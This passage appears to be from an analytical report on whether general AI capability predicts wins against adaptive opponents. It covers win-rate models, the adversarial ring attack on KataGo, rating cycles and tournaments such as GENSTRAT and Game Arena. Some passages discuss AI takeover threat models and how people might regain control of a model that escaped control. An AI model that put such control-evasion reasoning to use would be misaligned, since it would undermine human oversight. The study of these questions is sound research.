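Win rates then rise as fast as success on fixed tasks, but later. If capability grows by 14 ECI points a year and the opponent adds 28 points of difficulty, win rates always lag by two years.

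On the weak-loading hypothesis, general capability helps in contests, but each point helps less:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = λα(C − D′), with λ between 0 and 1

The delay now grows over time. Because capability has a smaller effect, other differences between models also matter more, so win rates correlate less with the index.

On the second-factor hypothesis, the result depends on an ability *S* that general capability doesn't supply, such as skill at predicting and misleading a rival:

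ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(S − D″)

Win rates then rise only when developers find a way to improve *S*. The formula could also include both *C* and *S*.

The next table uses invented numbers: α is 0.1, λ is 0.5, and the fixed task has a difficulty of 150.

| Year | Capability | Fixed task | Harder task | Weak loading | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 50% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 1 | 164 | 80% | 20% | 11% | 6% |
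| 2 | 178 | 94% | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 3 | 192 | 99% | 80% | 33% | 6% |

All three hypotheses fit the same poor result in year 0, so we can't tell which is right from one model's losses. But the AI would win half its matches in year 2 under the harder-task hypothesis and in year 4 under the weak-loading hypothesis. The second-factor hypothesis doesn't predict a date.

To tell them apart, researchers would need many models' results on the same task with and without an opponent, such as breaking into a network with and without a security team. They could then plot both sets of results against general capability. Parallel lines would mean the opponent only adds difficulty, while a shallower line with an opponent would mean general capability has a weaker effect there. The task has to be the same because slopes differ a lot even between fixed benchmarks, so a shallow slope in poker might have nothing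 to do with the opponent.

If models that do better at poker than their ECI predicts also do better than predicted in negotiations and simulated markets, those contests would seem to share some ability that the index misses. If a model's deviation from its predicted score in one contest is unrelated to its deviations in the others, the deviations are specific to each contest. The models compared should have similar release dates, so that shared progress over time doesn't affect the results.

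### How loosely a chain of correlations binds

Without such data, a forecaster has to use task horizon to predict the index, then use the index to predict performance in contests. Ho and colleagues' results imply a correlation of 0.92 between task horizon and the index. Suppose the correlation between the index and contest performance is 0.70, which is generous because it is about the typical correlation between two fixed benchmarks.

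These numbers leave a wide range for the correlation between horizon and contests. If two measures correlate with a third at *a* and *b*, then, as *when is correlation transitive* proves, their correlation with each other lies between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If *a* is 0.92 and *b* is 0.70, *ab* is 0.644 and the square root is √(0.1536 × 0.51) = 0.280. The correlation can therefore be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92, so the horizon could account for between 13% and 85% of the variance in contest results.

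If horizon and contest performance share nothing beyond the index, their correlation is the product of their correlations with the index, 0.64, as with factor loadings. The correlation reaches its upper limit when their residuals match perfectly and its lower limit when the residuals are exact opposites. A measured correlation well above 0.64 would suggest that the two measures share something the index misses, perhaps the ability to keep to a plan over many steps.

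Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, worked out how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a third correlation of a given size. To guarantee a correlation of 0.7 between horizon and contests, the correlation between the index and contests would have to be at least 0.92. These limits apply only when all the correlations come from the same set of models, which is rarely true of published figures.

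### An opponent looks for the worst case

One reason to expect more than a constant delay is that an opponent can exploit a single weakness that barely affects a benchmark average. A program that blunders in one position out of 1,000 scores about 99.9% on a random sample of positions, but an opponent who learns to steer the game towards those positions could beat it nearly every time.

Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average, over the players, of

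(best possible payoff against the others' strategies) − (actual payoff)

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against a random opponent, the player breaks even on average. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player loses half the rounds and wins a quarter, an average loss of 0.25 per round. If both players use the biased strategy, each could gain 0.25 per round by switching to paper, so the strategy's exploitability is 0.25. The player's average score against a random opponent would not reveal this weakness, however many rounds they played.

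The best-known example comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program and far better than any human. Programs like KataGo learn by playing against themselves. The attacker instead trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

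The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

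The new attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting well above the best human level. At ten million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs because it otherwise plays Go badly. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

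KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested such defences. After further training, an attacker won 65% of games against a defended version from December 2023, which again searched 4,096 positions per move. Attacker and defender then took turns to train for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all the earlier rounds, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it, even when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move. A program with a different kind of neural network was also vulnerable, losing 78% of its games to a ring attack.

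Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack is easy, but that none of their defences holds against an attacker who can adapt. Resistance to attack looks more like a separate ability than one that lags ordinary skill by a constant delay, since enormous skill in ordinary play did not bring it.

KataGo's inability to learn during a match weakens the analogy with general models, though. The program can lose ten games to the same trick without adapting. Human players can understand the trick and explain the defence to a novice, and a language model that could read the records of its own defeats might do the same.

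The defences also made attacks harder. A new attacker trained against the final defender won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Attackers also needed a great deal of practice against a frozen copy of their target. Wang and colleagues' ring attacker took about 2,200 days of computing on a single processor, or 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. Few opponents in real life can practise on a copy of their rival, but an AI's developer can, so people trying to regain control of a model might have the same advantage as the Go attackers if they had prepared in advance.

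Training against opponents seems to improve robustness, but not enough. In the video game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured exploitability by freezing a trained fighter and training a new one to beat it. A fighter trained in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all those trained in two-player mode. But the two-player methods also struggled to produce fighters that were hard to exploit.

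### Strength can go in circles

Elo ratings can't predict which move wins in rock-paper-scissors. All three moves get the same rating, so Elo gives paper a 50% chance of beating rock, even though paper always wins.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar circle among three real Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that evaluates positions and the other a network that proposes moves, and the third was an older program, Zen.

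| Match | Elo's prediction | Actual win rate | Prediction with a cyclic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating AlphaGo against move-proposing AlphaGo | 41% | 70% | 72% |
| Move-proposing AlphaGo against Zen | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| Zen against evaluating AlphaGo | 42% | 60% | 55% |

Each program beats the next one in the circle, and Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extended formula that gives every player a rating *r* and two further numbers, *x* and *y*, which describe its style:

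probability that *i* beats *j* = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ + xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ)

The added term can favour rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock, even when all three have the same rating.

The ECI formula has no term for playing style. That works for fixed benchmarks, but if styles affect who wins, someone could accurately forecast a model's index score and still mispredict which of two rivals it will beat.

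Circles may be rare among strong players, however. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied nine games that people play, including Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of the games, they generated about 1,000 computer players of varying strength. They found the mixture of players that no other player could beat on average, set its members aside as the first group, and repeated this with the rest. A large group means many styles beat one another in circles at that level of strength. The groups were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the strongest players, which gives the shape of a spinning top.

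*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in records of chess games. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are transitive, meaning that if player A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. But the advantages don't add up as Elo assumes, so Elo can rank players correctly and still give the wrong odds of winning.

Wang and colleagues see their Go results as evidence against the idea that circles disappear among the strongest players. Human amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals. The two findings can be reconciled because Czarnecki and colleagues mostly varied how far ahead their players searched, and none of those players had trained to beat one particular rival. A single rating probably works well among all-round players, but it can fail badly when one player is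 a specialist who has studied the other.

Some contests also don't follow the spinning-top pattern. In Blotto, where players secretly divide their forces among several battlefields, the number of strategies a player must mix keeps growing as play gets stronger. A security team that has to divide its time among hundreds of machines has a similar problem, although Czarnecki and colleagues treat Blotto as a theorist's game that few people would play for fun.

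### The opponent improves too

Success on a fixed task rises with the AI's capability alone. In a contest, the odds depend on the gap between the two sides:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C_AI − C_opponent)

If both sides gain 14 points a year, the win rate never changes. Unaided people don't improve nearly that fast, but people with AI tools improve as the tools do. If a security team relies on a model six months older than the attacker's, and only the models matter, the team is about seven points behind. With a slope of 0.1, the attacker then wins 67% of the time every year, even though a task horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year.

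This affects forecasts of who wins, but it isn't evidence that the AI lacks an ability. Testing against a fixed opponent, such as last year's security team with last year's tools, would show progress that doesn't appear in the win rate. The balance could also break down if only one side had the strongest models. If people lost control of a model, the defenders' best tool might be a copy of that model, and they might not trust it.

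Chance also limits how often a player can win. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that armies learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of the time. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. If the second tosses their coin instead of choosing, the first will win half the rounds on average, however intelligent they are.

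Near a limit like this, win rates flatten out as capability rises, which could look like a weak loading. A comparison with the best human players would help to tell the two apart. If their win rates flatten out at the same level, the game is causing the plateau.

Weisiger's military examples follow the same pattern of move and countermove. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and simple nets. But Weisiger mainly describes wars between well-armed powers, in which a prepared defender has large advantages. Weisiger thinks AI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in hacking. In games such as chess, the stronger player can win nearly every time.

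### Real strategic feedback is slow and scarce

A chess program can play thousands of games overnight and learn from every result. A company that enters a new market may wait years for the result, and even then luck may explain it. A learner needs about 400 results to distinguish a strategy that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50% (at two standard errors). That is easy in chess, but few executives make 400 major strategic decisions in a career.

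In the collection *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), Felipe Csaszar considers this lack of a clear performance signal the main obstacle to AI learning strategy. He thinks researchers can supply the signal by testing whether models predict how share prices react to strategic announcements, or by asking experts to compare plans by models with plans by people. He cites an earlier study in which experienced investors rated AI-written business plans above those of entrepreneurs at a leading start-up programme. But writing a plan that investors like is still a fixed task, because no competitor responds to it.

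In the same collection, Teppo Felin argues that AI can't do strategy at all, because it recombines past patterns while strategy requires reasoning about a future that breaks with them. Felin's example is a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, which would have called Galileo's theory wrong. Recent mathematics is a problem for this view. *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026), from the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, points out that AI now settles century-old conjectures every week, and those answers were not in its training text. But a proof can be checked within days, so mathematics doesn't refute Csaszar's narrower point about feedback.

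In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Gooen (2025) doubts that weak feedback is a serious barrier. AI has improved at parts of programming that are hard to verify, such as writing simple, maintainable code. Developers could test strategic skill with forecasting questions or games like Civilization 5, and human strategists have to learn from poor feedback too. These are good reasons to expect progress, but a model may learn less from substitutes for real feedback than from real contests. Of the three hypotheses, weak loading fits this best.

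### Does strategy come last?

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a blog post by benwr, proposes a separate milestone for strategic ability: the arrival of "strategically superhuman agents". These are AI agents better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills involved include predicting people and groups, persuasion, building coalitions, and planning over years while adjusting to events.

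By this argument, artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do everything people can, is the wrong thing to watch for, because an AI that can't solve a Rubik's cube can pay someone who can. But benwr expects AI agents to pose no threat to humanity's existence until they at least match people at strategy, and to become dangerous soon after.

The post also suggests that strategy could lag if AI companies automate their own research. Models might then improve very quickly while learning about people almost entirely from records, because live interaction is too slow. In that case, perhaps no realistic amount of computing would be enough for superhuman strategy. The post calls this possible but not plausible.

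In the comments, one reader objects that the milestone keeps moving, since people with better AI tools are harder to outmanoeuvre. Benwr accepts this but expects AI systems to be able to use most of the same improvements. Another reader notes that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with no money isn't a threat. Benwr's definition accounts for this by counting an agent's resources as part of its strategic power. Strategic power is therefore broader than adversarial performance, and a model could get much better against opponents without reaching the milestone.

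A reader of Gooen's post worried that strategy might be the last ability AI needs before it could take over the world, so work on AI strategists would bring the danger closer. Gooen finds this picture "too clean" and thinks different parts of strategic thinking will probably improve at different times, each with limited benefits. Gooen also expects some models to make a lot of money from programming or finance while their judgment in other areas stays poor. Their judgment would then lag behind their other abilities, but the lag wouldn't end in a sudden jump.

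The opposite view is that strategy consists mostly of general skills. To finish a week-long programming task, a model has to make a plan, change it when something breaks, and learn from context, for instance by reading an error message and trying another approach. The ability to model other people may come partly from training on text in which people bargain, argue and lie to one another. Philosophical Multicore adds that AI has repeatedly gained skills it recently lacked. AI could not reliably do arithmetic in 2021, so there is little reason to assume strategic planning will stay out of reach. This record is a good argument against a permanent gap, but it is compatible with a delay of several years.

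To test whether general skills are enough against an opponent who adapts, researchers could have a model play the same opponent repeatedly and study its defeats between matches. If a model with strong general skills soon closes most of the gap without further training, it probably doesn't need a separate strategic ability. If it keeps losing in new ways, as the Go programs did, the second-factor hypothesis becomes more likely.

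## Do generally stronger models win more often against other models?

Most data on how AI performs against opponents comes from tournaments between models, because they don't require recruiting human players. The results of two large tournaments from 2026 seem to conflict. In one, strength at 50 card games almost perfectly predicted average strength over six new games, which included a board game, a market and a negotiation. In the other, the best chess player among the leading models lost money at poker.

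### Fifty games that no model had seen

Famous games are poor tests of strategy because models have read so much about them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a program that writes the rules of new two-player betting games. One game uses eight cards: the ten, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player gets three cards and 10 chips, pays 3 chips into the pot, and bets. Between betting rounds, a player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of paying a chip. If either player then holds a pair, both secretly choose to press, hold or bluff, and the combination of choices determines who pays whom. At the end, the player with the higher total wins the pot. A pair of jacks adds 3 points to a player's total, and each king subtracts 3.

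The program tried 12,351 games, of which 2,000 passed automatic checks for balance and coherence. The researchers chose 50 that differed as much as possible, and 12 models played 40,412 matches on them. Each match is a single deal, and the two models play every deal twice with the seats swapped, which cancels some of the luck. Illegal moves hardly matter because the model gets a list of legal actions at each turn. Even the model with the most errors had only 0.33% of its moves replaced with random ones.

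To rank the models, the researchers gave each one a strength α and fitted this equation to all the matches:

margin = αᵢ − αⱼ + noise

The margin is model *i*'s chip gain minus model *j*'s, so if *i* wins 3 chips from *j*, the margin is 6. The strengths of all 12 models sum to zero. GPT-6 Astra has a strength of 0.72 and Llama 3.3 70B has a strength of -2.56, so the equation predicts that GPT-6 Astra will win by an average margin of 3.28 chips per game. The actual average was 3.20.

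The last column of the table shows the score on LMArena, the site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Shadarevian and colleagues use this score to measure general capability.

| Model | Strength (chips per game) | 95% interval | LMArena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 | 1474 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 | 1475 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 | 1497 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 | 1487 |
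| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 1472 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 | 1502 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 | not given |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | -0.03 to 0.13 | 1452 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | -0.14 | -0.22 to -0.06 | 1417 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | -0.47 | -0.56 to -0.39 | 1433 |
| Qwen 3.5 | -0.55 | -0.64 to -0.47 | 1441 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -2.56 | -2.67 to -2.45 | 1318 |

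Newer and larger models generally do better, and the top six are clearly stronger than the bottom three. The order within the top six is less certain. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1 joined in September and faced only three to five opponents each, so their intervals are wide.

These strengths measure how many chips a model wins, not how often it wins. A ranking based only on wins and losses correlated with the original at 0.77. The two rankings differ because some models win often but by small amounts.

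### Stronger models gain most where they must plan ahead

The gap between the best and the worst model is 3.3 chips per game over all 50 games and 5.6 over the eight hardest. The researchers defined "hardest" partly by which features separated the models, so a wider gap was likely. But the gap was also 5.2 chips on eight games they picked without looking at any model's results, using only how much the best action depends on unseen cards and on what happens later in the deal. Part of the widening comes from larger stakes. After an adjustment for stakes, the gap on the eight hardest games is 1.35 times the overall gap, down from 1.7 times.

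The researchers also found that strong models had a smaller lead in games where the relative value of actions depended more on the opponent. When an AI judge assessed the models' reasoning, the pattern was similar. Planning ahead and reasoning about one's own cards were associated with higher winnings in the games that demanded them, but reasoning about the opponent was not.

This could suggest that general strength helps less when the opponent matters, but these games are a weak test of that idea. The researchers estimate that adapting to a known opponent raises the payoff by at most 0.05 standard deviations in any of the games. The models also play single deals, with no memory of earlier ones and no information about whom they face. GENSTRAT therefore tests planning against an opponent that is trying to win, but gives models almost no chance to learn that opponent's habits.

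For 27 of the 50 games, the researchers could compute an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average when each side plays both seats. Ten models played 1,080 matches against these strategies. The best they could expect was to break even, and the five frontier models did, averaging -0.004 chips per deal (95% interval -0.24 to 0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

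GPT-6 Astra chose an action that lost nothing in expectation against the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions. Most other frontier models fell to between 87% and 95% on the hardest third of the games, though the researchers could score only two games in that third because the rest were too large to solve. On the games that separate models most, performance can therefore only be measured against other models.

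A model that breaks even against an equilibrium strategy can still be exploited, like the biased rock-paper-scissors player. None of the models varied its actions as the equilibrium requires. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same prompt ten times, it changed its answer in only 9% of the situations that called for variation. But in these games, a well-prepared opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from this habit if the top models played everything else perfectly.

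A model can also reason well about strategy and still lose to an opponent that plays badly. In a small card game with a jack, a queen and a king, GPT-6 Astra worked out that a player with the jack should bluff nine times in 13. But Llama 3.3 70B called every time it held the queen, and GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each of those bluffs. The model that ranks first overall had a strength of -0.95 on this game.

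Another experiment separates finding out what an opponent does from responding to it. Three models wrote complete strategy programs for 20 of the games, and other models played against the programs. On five games with a known best response, the researchers scored play from 0 (the worst possible response) to 1 (the best). Frontier models that could read the opponent's program scored between 0.98 and 1.02 (scores above 1 are sampling error). Without the program, GPT-5.4 scored 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.71. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. A fixed program can't adapt to the model, so the experiment doesn't fully test performance against an adversary. The results suggest that strong models respond very well to a strategy they know but have more trouble working it out from play.

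Matches between models also can't expose a mistake that all of them make, which is one reason to test models against people as well. On identical prompts, pairs of models with similar strength chose the same action more often than other pairs, even when the two models came from different developers.

### From card games to a market and a negotiation

Shadarevian and colleagues tested whether the ranking held in games progressively less like the original 50. They fixed their predictions for ten new betting games in advance, and the observed strengths correlated with the predictions at 0.96. On ten generated card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. They also built six games of other kinds, which ten of the models played.

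| Game | What it involves | Rank correlation with the 50-game ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Cards, secret objectives and accusations | 0.88 |
| Declare Race | Cards, timing and bluffing | 0.84 |
| Bargaining | A contract negotiation with private values | 0.82 |
| Board game | Secret goals on a partly hidden map | 0.79 |
| Market | Repeated competition between products | 0.78 |
| Market Salad | Drafting cards from a shared market | 0.66 |

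When the researchers averaged each model's strength over the six games, the correlation rose to 0.95. Averaging helps because success in each game depends partly on something specific to that game. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, came first in the board game and third in the market but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. By this reference's calculation from the published strengths, correlations between pairs of games range from 0.47 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. Epoch AI found a median of 0.73 for pairs of fixed benchmarks, so on this evidence, models' results correlate about as strongly between two contests as between two ordinary benchmarks.

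The agreement might reflect nothing more than general capability. To check, the researchers calculated a partial correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree after a third has explained what it can. With *x* as the 50-game ranking, *y* as the ranking on the six new games and *z* as the LMArena ranking, it is

(r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

For these ten models, the two game rankings correlate at 0.95, and each correlates with LMArena at 0.72. Controlling for LMArena, the correlation between the game rankings is (0.95 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²), or 0.90, with a wide 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.00. The researchers had planned this test for the three games that all ten models had finished by then, where the result was 0.98. They calculated the result for all six games afterwards. Controlling for the 50-game ranking instead reduces LMArena's correlation with the new games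 from 0.72 to below 0.2.

Some models do better or worse against other models than their general rank would predict, and these differences persist across sets of games. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 do better than expected from their LMArena scores on both the original 50 games and the new ones, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 do worse on both. We would expect this consistency if the games share an ability that LMArena scores don't capture.

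That ability needn't be specifically strategic, though, because LMArena measures general capability imperfectly. It records which answers people like, and people may not notice whether a long argument is correct. GPT-6 Astra ranks only fifth on LMArena among the models in the table, but it held the record ECI until November, so the ECI would probably put it first among them, as GENSTRAT does. If the researchers had held the ECI fixed instead of LMArena scores, the partial correlation might have been much lower. Some of the common ability may also be careful reading, since the games share an engine and a style of rulebook, and the rulebooks for the betting games run to as many as 39,000 characters.

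Much of LMArena's success also comes from telling strong models from weak ones. Among the five strongest of the ten models, its ranking is almost the reverse of the 50-game ranking (a rank correlation of -0.9), while the 50-game ranking still correlates with the new games at 0.7. This is weak evidence, because there are only five models and their intervals overlap, but it suggests that LMArena is little help in predicting which of two frontier models will win.

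### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, hosts a platform where models play well-known games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports full tournaments in three of these games, played by leading models as of February 2026.

Each pair of models played 40 games of chess. The models saw the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move.

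In poker, each pair played 20,000 hands of two-player Texas Hold'em, again with every set of cards dealt twice and the seats swapped. This tournament does let models adapt, because the hands come in runs of 100, during which a model can read the full record of earlier hands, including the cards its opponent held. The score is big blinds won per 100 hands, where a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

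Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players. Two are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a player each night. The rest try to identify them in discussion and vote them out. The models played 31,472 games. The rating compares win rates within each role, because werewolves and villagers don't have the same chance of winning.

| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (big blinds per 100 hands) | Werewolf (rating, %) |
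|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | -15 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 6 | -0.36 |
| o3 | 1009 | 30 | did not play |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 47 | -1.12 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27 | -5.28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | -19 | -5.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | -95 | -6.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 18 | -1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 13 | -3.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | did not play | did not play |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | -10 | did not play |

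In chess, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1,089 points above Claude Opus 4.5, which implies an expected score of 99.8% against it. In poker, however, Claude Opus 4.5 made a solid profit and Gemini 3 Pro lost money.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength isn't consistent across games, but they don't calculate how closely the rankings agree. Ten models have scores in both chess and poker. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the squares of *d* add up to 138, and the rank correlation is

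1 − 6 × 138 / (10 × (10² − 1)) = 0.16

The correlation is this reference's own calculation. It is 0.12 without DeepSeek V3.2, which came last in chess. Among the eight models that played Werewolf, Werewolf results correlate more strongly with chess results (0.62) than with poker results (0.21).

The researchers don't compare their rankings with the ECI, but comparing models from the same developer gives a rough idea of how much general capability helps. In four pairs, one model is larger or more expensive than the other: Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus and Sonnet, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. That model did better at chess in all four pairs and at poker in three. At Werewolf, it did better in three pairs, and the two Grok models practically tied. General capability therefore seems to help in all three games. The rankings conflict mainly because different developers'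 models are good at different games.

As in GENSTRAT, the ranking also depends on whether we count wins or winnings. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine poker opponents, but it came third because it won a lot from weak players. GPT-5 mini had by far the largest losses, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. A single rating hides results like these, even when there are no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

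### Why does poker give a different order?

Luck within the games probably doesn't explain the weak correlation between chess and poker results. The researchers repeated the chess tournament from 20 different openings, and only the top two models changed places. In poker, the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's result is a loss of 11 to 19 big blinds. But the comparison covers only ten models. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation is roughly -0.5 to 0.7, so the true value could be nearly as high as for a typical pair of benchmarks.

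The models were also all fairly strong, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. GENSTRAT's data show by how much. Suppose models' average strengths have a variance of *M*, and their departures from that average on single games have a variance of *I*. Their strengths on any two games then correlate at

M / (M + I)

After removing noise, Shadarevian and colleagues found an *M* of 0.76 and an *I* of 0.26, which gives a correlation of 0.75. Without Llama 3.3 70B, *M* falls to 0.19 and *I* to 0.13, and the correlation is about 0.6. This one very weak model accounted for three quarters of the variance in average strength. Game Arena included only leading models and their smaller versions, so we should expect its correlations to be lower than GENSTRAT's, even if the games in each were equally similar to one another.

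Much of the remaining conflict between the chess and poker results comes from Google's two models. The chess-poker correlation rises from 0.16 to 0.42 without Gemini 3 Pro, and to 0.62 when Gemini 3 Flash is also removed. Dropping models after seeing the results is a bad way to estimate the correlation, but it shows which models lower it. Their cautious poker play may be the cause. Gemini 3 Pro put money into the pot voluntarily in only 55% of hands and Gemini 3 Flash in 69%, compared with 79% to 96% for the others. When its opponent raised first, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and raised again only 6% of the time. Such caution loses chips in two-player poker because both players must keep making forced bets.

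Every model was instructed to start from game-theoretically optimal play and depart from it to exploit an opponent's habits. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have misjudged what optimal play is in a two-player game. The cautious style may be a single bad habit that two related models share, and a different prompt might partly correct it. If so, it is weak evidence about their general strategic ability. But playing more hands isn't enough by itself. GPT-5 mini opened the betting with 98% of its hands when it had the chance, and it lost more than any other model.

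A game's mechanics also affect how models rank. In chess, the best Gemini model needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average for illegal or unreadable moves, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. So the chess ranking partly measures how well a model keeps track of the pieces, which poker hardly requires. The ranking also reflects the quality of the models' moves. Stockfish, a very strong chess program, rated the weaker models' positions as about level after the opening and steadily worse after that.

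Errors can distort a ranking much more than this. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, in which 76 teams submitted 944 agents for four games. In the final stage, the share of games with at least one error depended heavily on the game:

| Game | Games with an error |
|---|---|
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% |
| Codenames (giving and guessing word clues) | 38.6% |
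| Secret Mafia (similar to Werewolf) | 50.3% |

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma is partly artificial, because the software replaced any invalid move with "cooperate". In Secret Mafia, the best agent in the small-model division made an error in four of its 130 games, while other players made errors in 129 of them. Games that broke off early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the usual eight to 12. An agent could climb the ranking by following the rules when other players didn't. *MINDGAMES* therefore treats the Blotto and prisoner's dilemma rankings as measures of strategy and the Secret Mafia ranking mostly as a measure of surviving other players' errors. These two kinds of ranking could disagree even if strategic ability were a single skill.

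Training on particular games can also put a weaker model ahead of a generally stronger one. In the same competition, a team called In2AI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the games. The model finished first across Blotto, Codenames and the prisoner's dilemma in the division with no limit on model size. It placed ahead of entries that gave GPT-5, a far more capable model in general, instructions but no extra training. However, the skills learned this way can be narrow. Another team's trained agents learned to beat particular Blotto allocations and ended up defecting every time in the prisoner's dilemma.

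Differences in training could also explain a lot about Game Arena's results. Chess and poker have large written records, and developers don't publish how much their models were trained on either. GENSTRAT's games were new to every model, so none had an advantage from practice, which may be the main reason its rankings agree so well. If so, a general ranking is a better guide to an unfamiliar contest than to a well-known one, where the forecaster would also need to know what the model was trained on.

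Finally, contests differ in how much time models have to think. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, had models fight a war game with identical armies on a partly hidden map, either in turns with unlimited thinking time or in real time. Kimi-K2-Thinking won every match in the turn-based version and ranked first of 14 models. In real time, it won 21% of its matches and ranked 17th of 18. For the nine models that played both versions, the two rankings correlate at -0.07, again by this reference's calculation.

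The cause is that longer reasoning leaves time for fewer actions, as two versions of the same Qwen model show. The version that reasons at length before acting was rated 128 points above the quicker one in the turn-based game but 184 points below it in real time, where it took 95 actions per game and the quicker one took 492. More thinking usually helps when there is no time pressure. In GENSTRAT, a larger thinking budget raised the winnings of all four model families tested, though the gain was statistically significant in only one.

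Li and colleagues conclude that models which excel at isolated reasoning don't necessarily win against opponents. Their results support a narrower claim, that time pressure reversed the models' ranking, because they don't compare the rankings with scores on fixed benchmarks, and the opponent was trying to win in both versions of the game. They also attribute part of GLM-4.6's success in real time to fast servers. A task horizon doesn't measure this kind of speed, so two models with the same horizon could differ tenfold in how quickly they respond to an opponent's move.

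## Can a model become more capable and yet easier to exploit?

Tournaments can show that a generally strong model loses at some game, but they seldom show why, because developers rarely publish what they trained the model to do. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, is an exception. It beat its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly every general test but lost far more money to simulated scammers, and Anthropic said which training it had removed.

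### A simulated year in business

The swindlers are part of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which tests whether AI agents can run a business over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. The machine's location costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance after a simulated year, averaged over several runs, usually five. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

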